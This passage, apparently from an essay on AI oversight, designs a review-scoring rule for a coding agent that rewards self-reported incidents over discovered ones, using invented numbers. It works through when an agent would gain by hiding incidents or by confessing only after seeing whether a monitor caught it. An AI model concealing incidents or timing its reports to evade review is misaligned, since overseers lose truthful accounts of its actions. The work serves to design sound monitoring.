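Operators can undo this separation after training if they choose between configurations by counting self-reports. A rule also has no effect on an agent that doesn't believe it. Pilots distrusted the FAA's first program because of what had happened in an earlier one, and Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

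### A rule for the coding agent

The opening example can now be redesigned with the same workload and reading time. Suppose 10 of the coding agent's 200 weekly actions are risky ones, such as deletions, edits to logs and commands that skip a check. The numbers are again invented.

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Light review | All risky actions and one in twenty of the others |
| Heavy review | All risky actions and half of the others |
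| Statement | After each task, the agent states whether it had an incident |
| Reported incident | Adds 4.5 points |
| Unreported incident that someone discovers | Adds 10 points |
| Decay | The score falls by 10% a week |
| Change of level | Heavy review starts at 3 points and ends when the score falls below 3, which also resets it to zero |

Light review takes about 40 minutes a week, and heavy review takes nearly three hours more. If an agent with a clean record reports an incident, its score starts at 4.5 and falls below 3 after four weeks. If it does not report the incident and someone finds it, its score starts at 10 and takes 12 weeks to fall below 3. If no other flag arrives, the operator spends about 11.1 extra hours on review in the first case and 29.7 in the second, so reporting reduces the expected review time if discovery is at least 38% likely.

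The audit floor has to provide that chance of discovery under light review. Suppose a monitor reads the agent's finished work and catches 40% of unreported incidents, and a quarter of the incidents it misses involve risky actions. If the reviewer finds all of those risky incidents and 5% of the other missed ones, the total chance of discovery is 57%. If the monitor caught only 20%, the total would still be 43%. The margin above the required chance is useful because later flags can overlap with the first and change the consequences somewhat.

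The monitor's alarms must stay hidden from the agent until it has made its statement. Otherwise the agent could wait to see whether the monitor had caught the incident and confess only if it had. Once the agent knows that the monitor missed the incident, only the reviewer's checks could still reveal it. The chance of discovery then falls to about 29%, and the agent does better by staying silent. The agent does find out immediately when a monitor blocks an action. It gets 4.5 points if its statement acknowledges the block and 10 if it does not. The absence of a block should not count toward the discovery probability.

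Resetting the score to zero when an agent returns to light review removes another incentive to hide incidents. Without the reset, the agent would still have about 2.8 points. Reporting a new incident would then lead to nine weeks of heavy review. Hiding it would lead to about eight weeks on average, given a 57% chance of discovery and 14 weeks of heavy review if discovered. The overseer should still keep every flag in a permanent log, which can help it judge the model version or the operator after the score has been reset.

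Adding more points for serious incidents weakens the incentive to report them, because the score decays by a percentage. Multiplying both penalties by ten would lead to 26 weeks of stricter oversight for a self-report and 34 for a discovered incident. Reporting would then be the better choice for the agent only if discovery were about 85% likely. The overseer can instead make oversight stricter during each week, for example by having a reviewer read every action. This increases both penalties in the same proportion, so the agent has as much reason to report a serious incident as a minor one. Actions that could do severe and irreversible harm still need approval before they take effect.

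The rule still separates careful agents from careless ones. If both report everything, an agent with an incident in 5% of weeks would average 2.25 points without the resets, while one with an incident in 20% of weeks would average 9. With the resets, the careful agent would spend roughly a fifth of its weeks under heavy review, compared with about a third if it hid every incident.
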